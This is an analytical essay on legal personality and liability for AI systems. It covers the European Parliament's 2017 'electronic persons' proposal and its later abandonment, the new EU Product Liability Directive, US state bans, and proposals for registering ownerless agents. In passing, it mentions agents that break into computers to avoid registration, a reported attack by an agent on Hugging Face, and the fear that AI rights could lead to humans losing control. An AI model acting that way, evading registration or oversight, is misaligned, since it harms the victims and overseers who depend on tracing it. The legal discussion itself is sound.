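Registering an AI system is harder than registering a company, because it is unclear what to register. A model may run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may replace it within months. If the model is the legal person, one copy's mistake could use up the money available to compensate people harmed by the other copies. If each copy is a legal person, an owner could create and delete defendants at will.

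Parliament would then have to decide whether AI persons must have owners. If they had owners, they would closely resemble companies, and the Commission thought they would probably need similar disclosure rules. If they did not, somebody would still have to provide the money for claims, and nobody would lose an investment if the system failed.

The Law Commission also said there would have to be a way to punish a system that committed a crime. A court could fine it or order its deletion, but deleting one copy achieves little if other copies keep running. Regulators can already order the recall of a dangerous product without a criminal conviction.

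The standard of care may be the hardest of these questions. Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, and the Commission doubted whether that suits a system that is better than a professional at some things and worse at others. For example, a diagnostic system might find more tumours than radiologists do but miss one that any radiologist would have seen. It would fall below the human standard on that scan, even though the hospital's use of it makes patients safer overall. Comparing it with other AI systems might be even harsher, because one excellent system could make all the others look negligent.

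Parliament could answer some of these questions differently for AI than it has for companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the rights and duties that usually come together, and choosing those that solve a particular problem. People might then be able to sue an insured AI system that had no right to buy shares or employ anyone. This approach is sensible, but the fewer rights Parliament grants, the more the system resembles an insured machine.

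### Agents without owners

Lawyers were discussing legal personality for AI long before the technology made the question urgent. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could become a legal person, but accepted that no program of the time justified serious judicial inquiry into the question. One of the article's thought experiments, described in *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, concerned an AI serving as an independent trustee, managing property for somebody else's benefit. This is a useful test because it involves a specific legal job. A trustee must be competent and must also be answerable if the money disappears, and a system could easily meet the first requirement but fail the second.

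The best case for personality today concerns an AI agent with no identifiable owner or operator, because most of the alternatives, including compulsory insurance and product liability, need a human or company to carry the obligation. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues address this problem in a paper that Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They base their model on medieval England's Charter of the Forest and related laws, which treated dogs and wolves according to how dangerous and domesticated they were.

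An agent with a known owner would carry a "digital collar" that identified the owner and described what the agent could do. An agent without a known owner could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues think that some ownerless agents would incorporate to get this access.

Whether agents registered would depend on how well network operators could exclude unregistered ones. An agent that could break into other people's computers might not need permission to go online, and the most dangerous agents would have the least reason to register. Boddy and colleagues also cite the Hugging Face attack as a warning, but that agent had a company behind it. Incorporation could still help with a harmless agent whose owner had died or dissolved the company that ran it.

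Jason Allen and Florian Gamper of Singapore Management University would keep liability with humans and existing legal persons. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they reject both AI personality and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools". The legal response would depend on how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is. Ordinary fault-based liability would be enough for some systems, but others would need strict liability or a ban. This approach works well for an unpredictable robot that has an owner, but it offers less to the victim of an agent that nobody owns, because banning the agent would not compensate them.

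Other critics worry less about unpaid claims than about humans losing control. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting AI almost any rights would lead to more, until humans lost control. They report that Delaware is exploring a company-like entity run entirely by an AI agent. They also argue that an AI system would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time to deserve rights as a human does, and that current systems are unlikely to be conscious. But companies have legal personality without being conscious, so the point about consciousness does not answer the argument from liability, and their case against company-style personality depends on the danger to human control.

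English companies have owned property for well over a century without getting the vote, so one right need not lead to all the others. But the rights companies already have may be enough to cause the trouble that Hoel and Aguirre fear. An AI system that could own assets, make contracts and hire people would have considerable power without further change in the law, and it could use it faster than a human board.

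Hoel and Aguirre want humans to control AI systems, each system to be registered, and its decisions to be readable in court. Turner and Boddy's group also favour some form of identification, although they are much more open to legal status for AI. Identification is useful even if AI systems never become legal persons, because a victim who can trace an agent to its owner can sue the owner. It would also reduce the number of ownerless agents, for which the case for personality is strongest.

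## The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and what legislators did instead

The European Parliament considered legal personality for robots eight years before the Law Commission did. In February 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Experts advising the European Commission rejected the idea in 2019, and the Parliament abandoned it in 2020. The EU has since concentrated on making manufacturers liable.

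### The draft and the votes

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, was in charge of the Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May 2016. The draft suggested that advanced robots could become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", as the legal news service Out-Law quoted it. The obligations would include making good any damage the robots caused.

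Fortune (2016) reported that Delvaux also wanted a register that would link each smart robot to a fund covering its liabilities. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA said that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the scheme would be bureaucratic and hold back robotics.

In January 2017 the committee backed a revised text by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Future Timeline's *EU considers “electronic personhood” for robots* (2017). The revised text had dropped the reference to "specific rights" and kept mainly a duty to pay.

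The full European Parliament adopted its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. EU Reporter (2017) gives this count, and the Parliament's minutes, published in Polish in the Official Journal as *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), confirm it. The Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but those figures come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital, or introductory paragraph, about how manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable for what robots do.

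The minutes also show that an amendment to delete electronic persons from the resolution failed narrowly, by 313 votes to 285 with 20 abstentions. Members removed a passage on a basic income and a proposal to help consumers claim compensation collectively. Delvaux was disappointed by the changes and blamed a "coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

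### What the Parliament asked for

Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59(f), at the end of a list of options that the Parliament wanted the European Commission to consider when assessing a future law. The other options included:

- compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would buy, as they do for cars
- a compensation fund, which would pay for damage that insurance did not cover
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance
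- a public register, in which anyone could use a robot's number to look up its fund and who had contributed to it.

Paragraph 59(f) suggested "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could then be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply when robots dealt independently with others, which could include making contracts.

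The resolution was not binding. The Parliament cannot propose most EU laws itself and can only ask the European Commission to propose them. EU Reporter explained that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused.

The request was also much weaker on electronic persons than on insurance. In an annex, the Parliament listed what it wanted the new directive to contain, including registration, compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons. It also stated in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage" responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot. Press coverage could give a different impression, as it later would with the Law Commission's paper. Gizmodo, for example, wrote in a caption to a picture of a humanoid robot that it could become an electronic person under "a proposed EU law".

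Supporters of the idea were responding to the problem that later concerned the Law Commission. Existing rules worked if a victim could trace a robot's behaviour to a human who could have foreseen and prevented it. The Parliament thought these rules would fail once robots took autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who had to pay compensation. It also doubted that the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive was enough, since victims had to prove a defect, and a robot that learned from experience might behave unforeseeably. If the robot itself were liable, the victim would not have to work out whether the manufacturer, programmer or owner was to blame.

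That would help victims, but the register and the insurance could provide the same benefit without changing the robot's legal status, as number plates and motor insurance do for cars.

### The open letter

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against the idea of electronic persons. She had already advised against giving robots legal personality in her study for the Legal Affairs Committee. The European Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, and Nevejans (2018) feared that it might include electronic persons. The letter had 156 signatories when Gizmodo reported on it, 257 by 8 June according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), and 285 when the Law Commission published its paper. The signatories, who included experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics, wrote that the status would be "ideological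 and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018).

The signatories rejected three possible models. If robots had the status of humans, they would gain human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. The company model was unsuitable because a company has humans to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. A trust would be very complicated and would still need a human trustee.

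The argument about human rights is weak against a legal status meant only to ensure that victims are compensated. A law could let victims claim against a robot's assets without giving the robot a right to dignity or wages. The sociologist James Hughes, who thought future robots might deserve rights, also told Gizmodo that the argument was circular.

The argument about companies applies in part, because somebody would have to manage the robot's money and respond to claims. But legislation could appoint an insurer or administrator to do this, much as New Zealand arranged for two people to act for the Whanganui River. Needing a human trustee is not a serious difficulty if the only aim is to pay victims, but it makes the robot's personality look unnecessary, since the trustee could hold the money for victims directly.

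The signatories also had an objection that applies to any version of the status. They thought the Parliament had overestimated robots, partly because of science fiction, and had wrongly assumed that nobody could prove who was responsible for them. Their view fits the robots of 2018 better than the AI agents of 2026, but greater autonomy has not usually hidden who runs these systems, as the Australian Medicare case showed.

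Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who was not involved in the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personality would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She added that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible. Her point about incentives is an especially strong objection to a narrow legal status, which could shield the manufacturer from liability unless the manufacturer had to fund it in full.

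Any version of electronic personhood would also need a workable test of autonomy. The Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". The RENFORCE Blog post, whose author signed the letter after attending a seminar on it, pointed out that even the Game of Life, a simulation that follows a few simple rules, could be said to take decisions. One speaker at the seminar questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status.

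### The experts' answer and the Parliament's change of mind

The European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* in November 2019. The group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. It reasoned that harm caused by even fully autonomous systems generally came from risks that the law could attribute to existing natural or legal persons. Where that was not the case, the group preferred new laws aimed at those persons over legal personality for the systems.

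The group also saw that an electronic person could not compensate victims unless it had money. Somebody would have to fund it, which would in effect cap liability at the amount provided. Victims would then try to hold the people behind it liable, as creditors do with companies. If the system earned its own money instead, legislators would have to decide how it could own assets and enter into transactions.

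The group also recommended that someone who uses an autonomous system should be no less accountable for the harm it causes than if they had used a human helper. The cleaning company would then answer for the robot cleaner that injures an infant much as it does for its staff.

In October 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, the Parliament said that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality, because harm from them is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems, keeping the insurance from its 2017 list but not the electronic person.

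Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued that the Parliament was wrong to refuse AI legal personality, and asked when new law is better than patching existing legal tools. But strict liability for operators would also have been new law, so the Parliament was mostly choosing whom the new law should make liable.

These events make the Law Commission's account incomplete. The Law Commission wrote that after the 2017 resolution "no further steps have been taken in that regard", which is correct if it means that the EU never created the new status. However, the European Commission sent the Parliament a formal response (listed on the tracking site Parltrack), its experts considered the idea and advised against it, and the Parliament then changed its position. A reader of the Law Commission's paper would not learn that the EU had examined the idea and rejected it.

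### The two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. This would have helped the patient harmed by a diagnostic system with many suppliers, but not the infant injured by a carefully made robot.

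The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Civil society groups objected in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025). They accepted that the proposal had needed improvement, but wanted work on new AI liability rules to begin immediately to fill the gaps its withdrawal would leave.

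The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces the 1985 directive. Liability is still strict, but software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

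The directive also requires courts to take account of a product's ability to go on learning after sale. In 2017 the Parliament had treated unpredictable learning as a reason why product liability might not be enough. But according to a recital in the new directive, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

The directive leaves some gaps. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the purely financial losses of investors who relied on an AI system's false statements. Only natural persons can claim, so a business that suffers damage has to rely on other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Someone harmed by an ownerless agent built from such software might have no manufacturer to sue. Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody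 could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed it.

Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, so on 5 December they had four days left. If a state missed the deadline, victims there would have to use the old national rules, because a directive works through national legislation and people generally cannot rely on one directly against a private company. Judges would have to interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as possible. Even in states that are on time, the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December. A robot sold in 2025 will generally remain under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030.

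The directive does not change English law, but it will affect English companies that sell AI products in the EU. The Law Commission's product liability proposals of October 2026 are similar to the directive in many respects.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have gone further than the EU and prohibited AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Utah's ban also covers bodies of water, land, plants and animals, so it would rule out legal personhood for a river like the Whanganui.

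These prohibitions stop an AI system from becoming a defendant, but they do not give its victims anyone else to sue. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and also make the people and companies behind them responsible for harm. Such prohibitions may also be easy to get around, because a company with human owners is still an ordinary legal person even if it lets an AI system make all its decisions.

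No legislature appears to have made an AI system a legal person. The Law Commission mentioned that Tokyo's Shibuya district gave an AI system "residency" in 2017, the same year Saudi Arabia gave the robot Sophia "citizenship", but neither was a general law allowing people to sue AI systems. Argentina's plan for "non-human corporations" and Delaware's interest in an entity run by an AI agent are closer to what the Parliament had in mind.

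### The 2017 and 2025 texts compared

In its resolution, the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on robots and to consider electronic persons while preparing it. The Law Commission wrote for anyone interested in AI and the law, and asked only for discussion. The Parliament was far more ambitious about legislation in general, but the two differed little on legal personality, because the Parliament also asked only for the idea to be considered.

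The Parliament was more pessimistic about existing law than the Law Commission. It stated that the traditional rules "will not suffice" when a robot can take autonomous decisions, whereas the Law Commission said autonomy can, but does not always, create liability gaps. The Law Commission's view is better supported, since the European expert group and the UKJT both thought the law could usually hold existing persons liable.

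The two bodies also had different systems in mind. The Parliament's proposed 2017 definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". A status based on that definition would have excluded agents that consist only of software, including the ownerless ones for which the case for personality is now strongest. The Law Commission discussed AI systems of every kind and treated agents as the difficult case.

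The Parliament had, however, thought more than the Law Commission about where compensation would come from. It listed electronic persons alongside insurance, a fund and a register, all of which could make a claim against a robot worth bringing. The Law Commission recognised that giving AI systems assets would be complicated, but did not discuss compulsory insurance or compensation funds in its pages on personality. It cited the resolution's recital on whether robots need a new legal category, but not paragraph 59, where the Parliament set out these more practical options.
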